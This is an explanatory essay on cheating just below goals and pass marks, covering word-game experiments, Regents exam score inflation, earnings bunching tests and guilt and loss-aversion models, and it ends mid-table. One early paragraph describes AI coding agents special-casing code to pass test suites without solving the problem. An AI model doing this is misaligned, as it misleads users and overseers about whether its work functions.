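# Cheating just below goals and pass marks, in people and in AI coding agents

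## Cutoffs, near misses and how hidden cheating is detected

People who fall just short of a target sometimes report that they reached it. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) describes a laboratory word game in which participants had one minute to make nine words from seven letters. Later, with the experimenters out of the room, they ticked a box on an answer sheet to report whether they had made at least nine words or fewer than nine. Participants who could earn $2 for a round falsely reported reaching the goal in 16 of the 33 cases where they had made eight valid words.

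Companies report surprisingly few small losses and many small profits, and exam scores cluster at pass marks. There are three competing explanations. The first is that a small lie near the cutoff earns the whole reward. The second is that narrowly missing a goal is itself a temptation, apart from the reward. The third, more sceptical explanation is that much of the pattern comes from extra effort, honest error and the selection of who ends up in the data, and rather little from cheating.

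A *cutoff* is a value of a score or result at which the consequences change sharply, such as nine words in this game, a pass mark or zero profit. The *shortfall* is the distance between what a person really achieved and the cutoff, which is one word here. A *near miss* is a true result with a small shortfall, and the researcher judges how small it must be. The $2 was an *all-or-nothing reward*, which pays in full at or above the cutoff and nothing below it. *Linear pay* instead rises by the same amount for every unit. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, ran the word game with both, offering some players 40 cents a word and others $3.60 for any round of nine words or more. Going from eight words to nine earned a player an extra 40 cents under linear pay and $3.60 under the all-or-nothing reward. Economists call a jump in the level of the reward a notch and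 a change in its slope a kink. Kleven (2016), in *Bunching*, uses this distinction to organise a literature that began with studies of taxpayers.

AI coding agents face cutoffs too. A *coding agent* is an AI model that writes, runs and edits software over many steps. It often has to pass every test in a *test suite*, the set of automatic checks used to decide whether a program counts as working. An agent that cannot pass the last test may turn to *special-casing*, which means writing code that returns the answers needed to pass particular tests without solving the general problem.

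### The rate of cheating and the number of cheats

Writers on this subject often conflate two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that people whose true results fall just below the line cheat at a higher rate than people far below it. The second is that reported results pile up just above the line.

Suppose 650 players miss a nine-word goal: 300 make eight words, 200 make seven, 100 make six and 50 make five. Another 320 make exactly nine. If one in ten of those who missed claims nine words, whatever their shortfall, there are 30 false claims from players with eight words, 20 from those with seven, 10 from those with six and 5 from those with five, or 65 in all. Nearly half the cheats are one word short because more players have that score, even though they are no more likely to cheat than the others. There is still an excess of reports at the goal, with 385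 players reporting nine words and 270 reporting eight, when the true counts are 320 and 300.

Suppose instead that a near miss does make people more likely to cheat. A fifth of the players with eight words cheat, 2% of those with seven, 1% of those with six and none of those with five. The total is 60 plus 4 plus 1, which is again 65, so the spike at nine is as tall as before. The two cases differ only lower down, where 240 players instead of 270 report eight words and 196 instead of 180 report seven. An observer who does not know the true counts would struggle to tell the cases apart from those differences. A high rate of cheating can also leave no visible spike. If only ten people finish one word short and half of them lie, the five extra nines are hard to notice among 320.

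New York's Regents examinations are statewide high-school exit exams, and for years teachers at the student's own school graded them. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues estimate that between 2004 and 2010 teachers inflated more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would have landed just below a cutoff. That is about 6% of all tests, because most students were nowhere near a cutoff. Black and Hispanic students, and students with weaker earlier scores or worse behaviour records, had their scores inflated more often than other students, largely because they were more likely to score close to a cutoff. Among students who did score close to one, the gaps largely disappeared, so the overall gaps are not good evidence that teachers favoured these groups.

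In a working-paper version of the same study, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2016) found that teachers were more likely to raise the score of a high achiever near the cutoff than that of a low achiever near it. Low achievers still gained more in total because more of them were near the cutoff. The two versions differ somewhat on the rates, but both attribute the difference in totals to how many students were near the cutoff.

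### Matching each report to a true record

The most direct way to find false reports is to keep a true record and compare each report with it. People who know about the comparison have a reason to be honest, so experimenters hide it. In the experiment by Schweitzer and colleagues, participants put their anonymous workbooks and answer sheets into separate sealed boxes. But in the final round, each participant had a different set of letters, which appeared on both documents. The experimenters could therefore match each claim to the words that participant had written without learning who the participant was. They could then calculate the rate of false claims at any shortfall by dividing the number of false claims by the number of opportunities to make one.

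Comparing a report with the true result can reveal an *overstatement*, meaning that the report exceeds the result, but not whether it was a lie or a miscount. Schweitzer and colleagues therefore compared overstatements with understatements. For each person, they calculated the share of missed rounds reported as successes and the share of successful rounds reported as misses. Carelessness should produce both errors at similar rates, whereas a wish to have reached the goal should produce only overstatements. Overstatements were clearly more frequent among participants with a goal, while the two rates were about level among participants without one. This is good evidence that some of the claims were lies, but weaker evidence about near misses in particular. Honest mistakes also cluster just below the goal, because miscounting by one word can turn an eight into a nine but not a five into a nine.

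Cadsby and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by having another participant mark each workbook, using a word list and a Scrabble dictionary. The workbook then went back to its owner, who could correct the marking before filling in the report. Owners misreported passively if they let a mistake in their favour stand, and actively if they overruled a correct mark to claim an extra word. Carelessness is a much weaker explanation for active misreporting, though a player may still be so sure of a word that they ignore the rater and never look it up.

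### Reading cheating from a distribution

Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have only the reported results, often many thousands of them, and no true record to check them against. They therefore look for *bunching*, where a smooth distribution would have more results just below a cutoff and fewer at or just above it. From this comparison they calculate the bunching estimate, which is the share of results that were moved.

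Suppose 10,000 students sit an exam with a pass mark of 50. An analyst first sets aside the scores around the pass mark where manipulation seems possible, say from 46 to 53. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the counts at all the other scores and extends it across the gap. The curve estimates how many students would have received each score if nobody had interfered.

| Score | Expected from the curve | Reported | Difference |
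|---|---|---|---|
| 46 | 180 | 170 | −10 |
| 47 | 185 | 155 | −30 |
| 48 | 190 | 120 | −70 |
| 49 | 195 | 65 | −130 |
| 50 | 200 | 350 | +150 |
| 51 | 205 | 275 | +70 |
| 52 | 210 | 225 | +15 |
| 53 | 215 | 220 | +5 |

The table shows 240 fewer students than expected below the pass mark and 240 more than expected at or above it. These totals should match if graders only lifted scores over the pass mark. In that case, they lifted 240 of the 10,000 students, or 2.4%, which is 32% of the 750 who would otherwise have scored between 46 and 49. If no score was lifted only part of the way, such as from 46 to 48, the table also shows the share lifted at each score below the pass mark, such as two in three at 49 and about one in eighteen at 46.

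Gibbs, Simcoe and Waguespack (2022), in *Does Earnings Management Matter for Strategy Research?*, applied this procedure to American public companies between 1992 and 2018. Their score was a company's profit divided by its assets in the previous year, and their cutoff was zero. They sorted the annual results into bins half a percentage point wide and fitted

$$P_x=\sum_{m=1}^{K}\beta_m x^m+\alpha_x+\gamma_x+\varepsilon_x$$

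where $P_x$ is the number of results in bin $x$ and the sum is the smooth curve, a polynomial of degree $K$. The term $\alpha_x$ applies only to bins in the zone below zero and measures what is missing there. The term $\gamma_x$ applies only to bins in the zone from zero upwards and measures the excess, and $\varepsilon_x$ is random error. A computer search tried many combinations of curve and zone. It discarded those in which the missing and excess totals differed significantly, and of the rest it kept the combination that best predicted data held back from the fitting. This was a twelfth-degree polynomial with a zone from −15% to +8%, and it implied that 15.5% of all the annual results had moved from loss to profit.

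That figure assumes that distortion stays inside the zone, that results outside it are accurate, and that the undistorted counts would run smoothly through it. The match between the missing and excess totals doesn't support these assumptions, because the search required it. Smoothness inside the zone is the hardest to check, and the estimate is sensitive to it. With financial and public-sector companies left out, the polynomial gives 10.5%, but Gibbs and colleagues got around 6% for the same group when they replaced the polynomial with a curve derived from the companies' cash flows.

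More data would not solve this problem. Huang (2026), in *Weak Identification in Bunching Designs*, studies people who adjust their income to a tax kink, and proves that two different strengths of response, each paired with its own equally smooth curve, can generate exactly the same observed distribution. Analysts cannot observe the curve inside the zone, so they cannot use the reports to choose between the two. Huang also allows for a background group who would report the threshold value under any policy. Even a precisely measured spike holds little information about behaviour if most of it comes from this group. The proof covers kinks and not notches, but an analyst of exam scores also has to estimate the curve where it cannot be observed.

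Exam scores have harmless spikes like these. The Regents examinations use a chart to convert raw points into a scale from 0 to 100. The conversion is not always one to one, which produces predictable spikes, and on some exams a score of exactly 65 is impossible. Dee and colleagues used the charts to allow for this in mathematics and science. They also kept only each student's first attempt at a subject, since resits can create a spike at the pass mark without anyone altering a score.

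People can also get past a cutoff by really improving their result. Companies that work harder because they are close to breaking even leave the same gap just below zero in the distribution of profits as companies that adjust their books.

### The standardised-difference test

A simpler test needs no fitted curve. It compares one bin with the two beside it. The accounting researchers David Burgstahler and Ilia Dichev introduced it in 1997 for company earnings, and most later work on the subject has used it or argued with it. One takes the count in a bin, subtracts the mean of its two neighbours, and divides by the standard deviation of that difference:

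$$z_i=\frac{n_i-\tfrac{1}{2}(n_{i-1}+n_{i+1})}{\sqrt{V_i}}$$

Lahr (2014), in *An improved test for earnings management using kernel density estimation*, gives the variance in full. With $N$ observations in total, a share $p_i$ of them in the bin and a share $s$ in the two neighbours together, it is

$$V_i=Np_i(1-p_i)+\tfrac{1}{4}Ns(1-s)+Np_is$$

Burgstahler and Dichev left out the last term, which arises because an observation that falls in one bin cannot also fall in another.

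In the exam table, 65 students scored 49. The neighbouring counts are 120 and 350, with a mean of 235, so the difference is −170. The standard deviation is 13.4, so the standardised difference is −12.7. (Leaving out the last term would give −12.8, so it makes little difference here.) Chance alone rarely produces a value above 2 or below −2, so a score of 49 is far rarer than chance would explain.

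The standardised difference is a poor measure of how much cheating there was because it also depends on the number of students. With a fifth as many students and the same proportions, the counts would be 24, 13 and 70, and the standardised difference would shrink to −5.7, although the share moved would be the same. The raw gap of 170 is also misleading. It is larger than the fitted curve's estimate of 130 missing because the test assumes that the neighbouring bin at 50 is unaffected, when it already contains the lifted scores.

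The test assumes that honest counts in three adjacent bins fall on a straight line, but they do not at the peak of a distribution. If nobody cheats and three bins around the peak hold 180, 240 and 180 of 10,000 results, the middle bin still gets a standardised difference of +3.3. Burgstahler and Chuk (2015), in *Do scaling and selection explain earnings discontinuities?*, therefore treat a significant result as inconclusive when the peak falls in the bin just above the cutoff.

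Bin width matters too. If the bins are much wider than the amount by which anyone can shift a result, the bin below the cutoff fills up with results too far away to be shifted past it, and the gap fades. If they are much narrower, the gap spreads over several bins and no single one stands out. Burgstahler and Chuk suggest setting the width to roughly the amount a company of a given size can shift at acceptable cost. That is sensible, but it requires a guess about the behaviour under study. Lahr objects that researchers pick the width arbitrarily and can also slide the set of bins to the left or right. He also shows that rounding earnings forecasts to the nearest cent can produce an apparent break. When Lahr let the data determine the amount of smoothing, many of the breaks in earlier earnings studies became much less significant. This result is part of a long dispute over what company earnings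 near zero show.

The distribution alone cannot show which individuals cheated. Burgstahler and Chuk write that a break in the distribution for companies is evidence that some firms acted to avoid falling short, but does not identify which ones. In the exam table, 350 students have a reported score of 50, whereas the curve predicts 200 without any manipulation. The odds that any one of those 350 scores is genuine are therefore four to three.

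## First view: near the goal a small lie earns the whole reward

The simplest explanation of cheating near a cutoff assumes only that people want money and have a conscience. With an all-or-nothing reward, everyone who falsely claims to have reached the goal gains the same amount, but someone who finished one word short tells a smaller lie than someone who finished six words short. If smaller lies cause less guilt, the person one word short is more likely to lie, regardless of how it feels to miss narrowly.

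### Weighing the bonus against guilt

Cadsby and colleagues turned this argument into a model. They based it on the economist Gary Becker's 1968 explanation of crime, which compares an offender's gain with the expected punishment, but they replaced punishment with guilt. In the model, a worker learns how much they produced and then decides how much to report, with nobody checking.

Let $q$ be the worker's true output, $t$ the target and $B$ the bonus for reaching it. The smallest lie that earns the bonus is the shortfall, $t-q$. Let $U$ be the value that the worker places on money, and $G(c)$ the guilt from over-claiming by $c$ units. The worker cheats when

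$$U(B) > G(t-q)$$

and otherwise reports the truth. The left side is the same for everyone who missed, because a miss by one unit and a miss by six both pay nothing. Only the guilt on the right side changes with the shortfall. Cadsby and colleagues assume that it never falls as the lie grows. They let it jump at the first false unit, since some people may find any lie hard, and they leave open whether each further unit adds more guilt than the last or less.

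This view implies only that a worker who would cheat when three units short would also cheat when one unit short. For cheating to be more common near the goal, at least some people must feel guiltier about bigger lies, and whether they do is a factual question. Workers who feel equally guilty about every lie would cheat at any shortfall or at none, so a group made up entirely of such workers would cheat at the same rate however far they were from the goal.

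The experiment's pay rates, 40 cents a word under linear pay and $3.60 for reaching nine words under target pay, show how the temptation changes with distance. A player who falsely reports nine words gains the following amounts over honest pay:

| True words | False words needed | Gain under linear pay | Gain under target pay | Target-pay gain per false word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | $0.40 | $3.60 | $3.60 |
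| 3 | 6 | $2.40 | $3.60 | $0.60 |

Under linear pay, each false word earns 40 cents, so by claiming nine words, a player with three gains $2.40 and a player with eight gains 40 cents. Under target pay, both gain $3.60, although the first claims six false words and the second only one. Switching to target pay therefore raises the gain from lying by $1.20 for the player with three words and $3.20 for the player with eight. These increases equal what each would have earned honestly under linear pay and loses under target pay, so the switch adds the most temptation for people who have just missed the target.

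### What 158 students claimed

Cadsby and colleagues tested the model on 158 economics and business undergraduates at a Canadian university. They paid 52 by the word and 56 for reaching a target. The other 50 played in a tournament that paid $3.60 for each round a player scored at or above the session's 85th percentile. The nine-word target had been the 85th percentile in a trial run, so honest players could expect to win the bonus about equally often under target pay and in the tournament. Everyone played seven paid rounds and reported a score for each after another student had marked the workbook. Nobody mentioned an audit, but the experimenters secretly matched reports to workbooks, as Schweitzer and colleagues had done.

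| Average per player over seven rounds | Linear pay | Target pay | Tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct words | 41.6 | 43.8 | 42.4 |
| Over-claimed words | 1.52 | 4.34 | 1.58 |
| Over-claimed words, active only | 1.29 | 4.07 | 1.38 |
| Share of players who actively over-claimed | 25% | 46% | 26% |

Players produced about six correct words a round under all three schemes, and the small differences could easily be chance. But under target pay they over-claimed more than two and a half times as many words as under either alternative. The gap was just as wide for active over-claims. If the schemes made no real difference, a gap this large between target and linear pay would turn up in about one in forty experiments.

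That calculation treats the players as independent, but Cadsby and colleagues ran only one session for each scheme. If something unusual happened in the target session, such as a remark that made cheating seem normal, we couldn't separate its effect from the effect of the pay. The comparison is therefore between just three groups of students, which makes it less reliable than the number of participants suggests.

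The evidence on distance comes from within the target session and does not have this problem. Cadsby and colleagues took the rounds in which a player made fewer than nine words and used a logit regression to relate the odds of a false claim (the probability of cheating divided by the probability of not cheating) to the shortfall. The coefficient on shortfall was −1.486, so each additional word of shortfall divided the odds by about 4.4. For active cheating the coefficient was −1.900, and each word divided the odds by about 6.7. With the first coefficient, a player who would cheat 30% of the time when one word short would cheat about 9% of the time when two words short and 2% when three words short. With the second, the figures would be about 6% and 1%.

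This steep decline is what the model predicts if guilt rises with the size of the lie, but it could also reflect differences between players. The regression gives each player a personal tendency to cheat but assumes that this tendency is unrelated to how well they play. *Cheating in the workplace*, by Vlassopoulos, Prowse and Gill, found in an online experiment with paid tasks that more productive workers behaved more dishonestly. If the same was true of the word game, the players who most often finished one word short were also the most willing to cheat, and some of the decline was unrelated to the size of the lie.

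### Over-claims that earned nothing

In the model, a player under target pay either tells the truth or lies by exactly enough to reach nine. The model predicts that nobody will make an over-claim that brings in no money, because it would only add guilt. Yet of the 4.07 words that the average target-pay player actively over-claimed, 1.03, or about a quarter, had no effect on pay. Some of these raised a report from, say, seven words to eight, still short of nine. Others took a report past nine, as when a player with seven words claimed twelve and needed only two of the five false ones.

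Cadsby and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest three reasons. Players who had decided to cheat may have claimed a little more than nine because they thought exactly nine would look suspicious. Some may have believed that an invalid word was correct. Others may have missed the rule against using two forms of the same word, such as a singular and its plural.

A player who disguises cheating may still be weighing benefits against drawbacks, but the model leaves out one drawback, the fear of looking like a cheat. The other two reasons are more damaging. A player who mistakes an invalid word for a valid one will count it whether or not it affects pay, so some of the over-claims that earned the bonus were probably honest mistakes too. Honest mistakes that reach the goal come mostly from players just below it, so they also make distance from the goal appear to affect cheating more than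 it does.

Cadsby and colleagues therefore made a stricter comparison, counting only over-claims that affected pay and only rounds in which a player could gain by cheating. Target pay still produced 0.50 false words a round, against 0.18 under linear pay and 0.20 in the tournament. The ratio is about as large as before, but the statistical evidence is weaker, with p-values just above the usual 5% limit. The comparison is also somewhat biased against the hypothesis, because it drops unpaid mistakes from the target-pay total but keeps similar mistakes in the linear total, where every false word pays. The results suggest that honest mistakes inflated the figures but do not explain the difference between the schemes.

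### Jensen's case against targets

Cadsby and colleagues designed their experiment to test a proposal by the economist Michael Jensen. In *Paying People to Lie* (2003), Jensen argued that companies should keep budgets for planning but stop tying pay and promotion to them. In the typical executive contract he describes, the manager gets no bonus until the result reaches about 80% of the budget. At that point the manager gets a lump sum, and the bonus then grows up to a cap at around 120%.

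A manager just short of the hurdle can reach it by bringing next year's sales into this year or pushing this year's expenses into the next. Jensen gives the example of a heavy-equipment maker whose managers shipped unfinished machines from England to the Netherlands so that they could book the sale in time, then finished them at great cost in a warehouse near the customer. Managers too far below the hurdle to reach it have the opposite incentive. They have already lost this year's bonus, so they gain by making a bad year worse, taking future expenses now and saving revenue for later. Players in the word game could not shift results this way, because they could not carry words from one round to the next. In a company, such shifting would widen the difference between a near miss and a distant one, since managers near the hurdle would overstate their results while those far below understated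 them.

Jensen proposes making pay rise in a straight line with results. A given result then earns the same amount wherever the target is set, and nobody gains by negotiating a low target or by nudging a result across a threshold. A smooth curve would still give managers a reason to shift results between years. For example, a contract might pay $10,000 for 80% of budget, $12,000 for 100% and $20,000 for 120%. A manager who could hit the budget every year could instead alternate between 80% and 120%, raising the average bonus from $12,000 to $15,000.

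Jensen's summary of the paper claims that purely linear pay gives no incentive to lie. Later he concedes that pay still rises with reported performance, so dishonest managers may still inflate their figures, and that only good controls and heavy penalties can stop them. Linear pay removes the extra reward for the last unit before the target, but every falsely claimed unit still earns something. As Cadsby and colleagues point out, linear pay would lead to unlimited over-claiming if lying had no downside for the liar. Jensen's argument works only if something, such as guilt, holds people back.

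### When linear pay produces more cheating

Whether linear pay reduces cheating depends on how guilt grows with the number of false words. Two invented players show why, if we measure guilt in dollars and treat every dollar as equally valuable. Anna feels 50 cents' worth of guilt for one false word, $2 for two and $4.50 for three, and her guilt keeps rising in this way. For a bonus of $3.60, she cheats when she is one or two words short. Under linear pay of 40 cents a word, she never cheats, because each false word adds more than 40 cents' worth of guilt.

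Ben feels $4 worth of guilt about any lie, however large. He will not lie for $3.60, so he is honest under target pay. Under linear pay, eleven false words in a round would earn him $4.40, which is more than his guilt. Each further false word would add 40 cents and no guilt, so he would have no reason to stop. Replacing target pay with linear pay would therefore make Anna honest but lead Ben to cheat.

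Cadsby and colleagues work through nine possible combinations of behaviour under the two schemes. Linear pay produces less cheating in two of them, the same amount in two and more in five. Theory alone therefore cannot show that Jensen is right. Linear pay could still produce less cheating overall, because most people might fit the first two combinations.

In the experiment, most students seem to have been more like Anna than Ben. But the student who cheated most overall was under linear pay. That student over-claimed 38 words, worth $15.20, and accounted for 48% of all the false words in that session. The other 51 students averaged 0.8 false words each. Under target pay, the student who cheated most accounted for 13% of the false words, so the cheating was spread much more widely.

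An employer using linear pay can look for false reports by checking the largest claims, and Cadsby and colleagues expect such audits to limit cheating. Under target pay, a false report of nine looks the same as an honest one, so they suggest checking a random sample of everyone who claims to have reached the target.

### Whether larger lies cost more

The word game cannot show that guilt rises with the size of a lie, because players' own ability determined how large a lie they needed. *The Aversion to Lying* (Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues, 2009) came closer by holding the reward fixed while the size of the lie varied. The researchers gave 278 students in Stockholm a test of knowledge and reasoning and ranked them on a scale from 1 to 100. In most sessions, students acting as sellers could send a message about their score to an anonymous buyer. The buyer profited from a contract only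 if the seller's score was above 70, but the seller earned the same from a contract at any score. Sellers with scores of 65 and 10 therefore had the same financial reason to claim 75.

Between 40% and 77% of the sellers below the cutoff lied, depending on how they could word the message. Each point closer to the cutoff raised the probability of lying by about 0.4 percentage points, so a seller 50 points closer was roughly 20 percentage points more likely to lie. The effect was weaker when the analysis controlled for sex and university, and it was not statistically significant among students of the Stockholm School of Economics. Lundquist and colleagues acknowledge that people who do well on such a test may simply be more willing to lie.

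Even at face value, this slope is gentle. Sellers at the very bottom had to invent about 70 points, yet their rate of lying was less than 30 percentage points below that of sellers just under the cutoff. In the word game, a single word made a large difference. The two scales are not directly comparable. A false score in Stockholm was also plainly false, whereas a player who claims one word too many can call it a slip or half believe the word is valid. That excuse may explain some of the steepness in the word game.

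Hilbig and Hessler (2013), in *What lies beneath*, provide better support for the model. They noticed that bigger lies had also brought bigger payoffs in earlier studies, so people who avoided big lies might have been avoiding the money. They designed a dice game to separate the two and ran it anonymously with 765 people. People were less likely to lie the further their true roll was from the number they had to report to gain. Since the dice set that distance, skill at a task cannot explain the result.

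In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie*, Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel (2018) studied what people do when a bigger lie does pay more. Participants drew a random number, could report any number, and were paid according to the number they reported. The most common lie was the highest number available. For the people who told it, the extra money from each step up must have outweighed the extra guilt, which makes them more like Ben than Anna. Other participants lied but reported less than the maximum, as people would if their guilt rose quickly with the size of the lie.

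However, these partial lies were more common when the experimenter could not see the true number. Guilt about the size of a lie should be the same whether or not anyone can see the truth, so at least some of the restraint was probably concern about appearances. A middling report can pass as honest only if the experimenter doesn't know the true number. Many of the Stockholm liars likewise claimed scores only 0 to 15 points above the cutoff. But concern about appearances would not by itself make cheating more common after a near miss, because the person paying cannot tell whether a player who reports nine words really had three or eight.

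The evidence therefore supports the assumption about guilt for only some people, but that is enough for the model to produce more cheating near a cutoff. Guilt may not be the only cause. Cadsby and colleagues suggest that someone who works hard and just misses may find the scheme unfair and use that to justify cheating. Fei Song, one of Cadsby's co-authors, later speculated to SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, that people feel much worse about missing a target by a small margin than by a large one. Either reaction would increase cheating just below the cutoff, even among people who felt equally guilty about a one-word lie and a six-word lie.

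## Second view: narrowly missing a goal adds its own temptation

Older research supports Song's guess that a narrow miss feels worse than a wide one. Zhang and Covey, in *Past and Future Implications of Near-Misses and Their Emotional Consequences*, cite a 1982 study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who described two men who missed their flights, one by five minutes and the other by half an hour. 96% of participants thought the man who missed by five minutes would be more upset, although both men had lost the same thing.

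Someone who makes eight words when the goal is nine can easily imagine having reached it, so admitting failure hurts more. A false claim of success also feels closer to the truth, which makes it easier to excuse. On this view, the hurt would tempt people who just miss to lie even if no money depended on the claim and they felt equally guilty about every lie.

### Why a narrow miss hurts

A counterfactual is a thought about something that could have happened but did not. Most counterfactuals include a condition, as in "I would have caught the plane if the taxi had been faster", but "I almost caught the plane" does not. Kahneman and Varey (2008), in *Propensities and Counterfactuals*, first published in 1990, call such statements close counterfactuals. They treat them as claims that events really did come close to turning out differently. So "I almost made nine" is true for a player who made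 eight words but false for one who made three.

A small shortfall is only a rough measure of this closeness. In the experiments in *Understanding 'almost'*, people said that something almost happened when a small change to its cause would have made it happen. They were also more likely to say so when they had not expected it to happen. By this standard, a player who runs out of time halfway through writing a ninth word came closer than one who spent the last twenty seconds staring at the letters, though both finish with eight. A player who usually makes five words may also feel more strongly that they almost made nine than one who usually makes nine.

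Near misses can make a better result feel worse. Medvec and Savitsky (1997), in *When Doing Better Means Feeling Worse*, found that students who had just missed the next grade up were less satisfied than students with the same grade who had only just reached it. *When less is more* (1995) describes a similar reversal at the 1992 Summer Olympics, where bronze medallists tended to be happier than silver medallists. The usual explanation is that silver medallists think about the gold they missed, while bronze medallists think about how close they came to winning no medal.

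These reversals probably exaggerate the effect of a near miss, because the happier group had also just escaped something worse. A player with three words hasn't narrowly escaped anything worse, so we have less reason to expect that player to be happier than one with eight.

The effect also depends on whether the result is final. Zhang and Covey asked 35 students to read about a football match in which a shot narrowly missed with the scores level, and to judge which team would be in the better mood. When the shot came two minutes before the end, 13 of 17 students chose the defending team. When it came eight minutes after kick-off, only 7 of 18 did, and many gave reasons based on what could happen in the rest of the match. An early near miss can leave people hopeful, so a salesperson who is one car short with a week to go may simply try to sell another. In Schweitzer and colleagues' word game,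 however, participants checked their work only after the last round, when they could no longer improve any score.

This research is about feelings, and participants in the flight and football studies judged the feelings of imaginary people. We need evidence that thinking about a success that nearly happened makes people more willing to lie before we can connect this research to cheating.

### Lies that could have been true

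In *Justified ethicality* (2011), Shalvi, Dana and colleagues asked people to roll a die in private and report the result, with more money for higher numbers. Some participants rolled once. Others rolled three times, supposedly to check that the die was fair, but only the first roll counted. Those who rolled three times lied more, and their reports looked as if they had chosen the highest of their three rolls. If everyone did that, 42% would report a six and fewer than one in 200 a one.

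The extra rolls changed neither the pay for a given report nor the size of the lie needed, so they should have made no difference if guilt depended only on the size of the lie. Shalvi and colleagues also found that people judged such lies less unethical when the liar had seen the desired number on a roll that did not count. Someone who rolls a two and then a six can report the six and feel almost honest, because the six did appear.

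*What Provides Justification for Cheating* (Bassarak, Leib and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people must roll the desired number themselves before they will falsely report it. 181 students made one roll that counted, then saw two extra rolls that did not, made either by themselves or by another participant. Reports averaged between 4.23 and 4.43 in all three versions of the experiment. The average would have been 3.5 if everyone had reported honestly and 4.96 if everyone had reported the highest of the three rolls. Students lied about equally whoever had made the extra rolls, and many did not report the highest number they saw.

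Bassarak and colleagues had no group that saw only one roll, so their experiment cannot show that the extra rolls caused any of the lying. If students had borrowed from the later rolls, those who reported a high second or third roll should also have reported a higher first roll. The experiment found no such link, but this is only weak evidence against borrowing, because the students reported the later rolls themselves. Someone who moved a six from the second roll to the first may have reported a low number in its place.

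People may also imagine such alternatives because they already want an excuse. *Motivated Counterfactual Thinking and Moral Inconsistency* (Effron, Epstude and Roese, 2024) reviews studies in which people judged a lie less harshly after being prompted to imagine how it could have been true. The effect was strongest when the lie suited their politics. Effron and colleagues argue that people choose the alternatives that justify what they want to justify. A player who found three words could do this too, by imagining that easier letters would have produced nine. But the alternatives that come to mind unprompted tend to be easy to imagine, and finding one more word is easier to imagine than finding six.

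The dice studies support the second view only by analogy. They show that people lie more readily when they have seen the result they wanted, which is different from narrowly missing it. Someone who rolled a one and then a six saw the desired result, but the roll that counted was five below it. The studies don't show whether being one word short has the same effect.

### Goals as reference points

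Another version of the second view starts from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value outcomes. They argued that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss compared with some reference point. Heath, Larrick and Wu (1999), in *Goals as reference points*, proposed that a goal can be that reference point, so that a player aiming for nine words experiences eight as a loss. Let $x$ be the number of words minus nine. The usual formula for the value of a result is

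$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{a} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{b} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

Here $\lambda$ is greater than one, so a loss matters more than an equal gain (loss aversion). The exponents $a$ and $b$ lie between zero and one, so each further word above or below the goal matters less than the one before (diminishing sensitivity). The curve is therefore steepest close to the goal.

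The formula explains effort well. A ninth word is worth more to a player with eight than a sixth word is to a player with five, so the player with eight should try harder. FORRT's *Goals as Reference Points*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one successful replication, in which Au and Feldman (2024) found that people were more willing to make an effort for near goals than for distant ones.

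In *The Dark Side of Goal Setting*, an earlier account of their word-game experiment, Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma (2002) extended this reasoning to cheating. They pointed out that people care more about cutting a $100 loss to zero than about cutting a $2,000 loss to $1,900, and concluded that people close to a goal would be more likely to cheat. But both steps in that example are the same size, whereas a false claim to have reached nine words has to cover the whole shortfall, however large.

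Suppose $\lambda$ is 2 and $b$ is one half, so missing by $s$ words feels like a loss of $2\sqrt{s}$. Suppose also that falsely claiming exactly nine words removes this loss, just as really making nine would.

| True words | False words needed | Total gain from claiming nine | Gain per false word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

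The player with eight words gains the most per false word but the least in total. Whether that player is the most likely to cheat depends on whether guilt grows with the number of false words. If a lie of any size causes 3 units of guilt, players with five or six words cheat and those with seven or eight are honest, which is the opposite of a near-miss peak. If each false word causes 1.2 units of guilt, players with seven or eight words cheat and those with five or six do not.

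More generally, let guilt be $ks^{c}$. A player cheats when

$$\lambda s^{b}>ks^{c}$$

If $c$ is greater than $b$, guilt grows faster than the loss as the shortfall grows, so only players near the goal cheat, while if $c$ is smaller than $b$, only players far from it do. Loss aversion does not affect this comparison, because $\lambda$ multiplies the gain by the same number at every distance. Loss aversion gives everyone who missed a stronger reason to cheat, but explaining why cheating would peak just below the goal also requires an assumption about how guilt grows.

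That assumption has to be stronger here than in the simpler guilt model, where everyone who misses has the same amount to gain. If goals are reference points, players further from the goal have more to gain, so guilt has to rise fast enough with distance to outweigh the extra gain.

Research on close counterfactuals suggests that a near miss can hurt more than a distant one. If so, making eight words may feel worse than making five, whereas on the value function five is always worse. Suppose a miss by one word causes 5 units of disappointment, a miss by four words causes 2, and any lie causes 3 units of guilt. The player with eight words then cheats and the player with five does not. This gives a peak in cheating just below the goal without assuming that bigger lies cause more guilt. In their 2004 paper, Schweitzer and colleagues argued that near misses produce vivid thoughts of success,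 which make failure harder to admit, and that small lies are easier to justify. They no longer derived their prediction from the value function.

### Nine words with and without pay

To set a difficult goal, Schweitzer and colleagues first had 70 people play the word game and chose nine words, which was at the 90th percentile. They then randomly assigned 154 undergraduates to three conditions. They told 57 to do their best. They gave 44 a goal of nine words per round, with no payment for reaching it, and told them that many earlier students had managed it. The other 53 had the same goal and could earn $2 for each round they reached it.

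Participants without paid goals received $10 in advance, whatever their results. Those with paid goals each received an envelope of 14 one-dollar bills and had to return what they had not earned. After two practice rounds, everyone played seven rounds that counted. Even the participants without a goal then had to report whether they had made nine words.

| | No goal | Unpaid goal | Paid goal |
|---|---|---|---|
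| Average valid words per round | 5.46 | 5.83 | 6.17 |
| Participants who overstated at least once | 6 of 57 (11%) | 10 of 44 (23%) | 16 of 53 (30%) |
| Rounds with eight valid words that participants overstated | 4 of 27 (15%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 16 of 33 (48%) |
| Rounds with seven or fewer that participants overstated | 5 of 324 (2%) | 4 of 239 (2%) | 20 of 248 (8%) |

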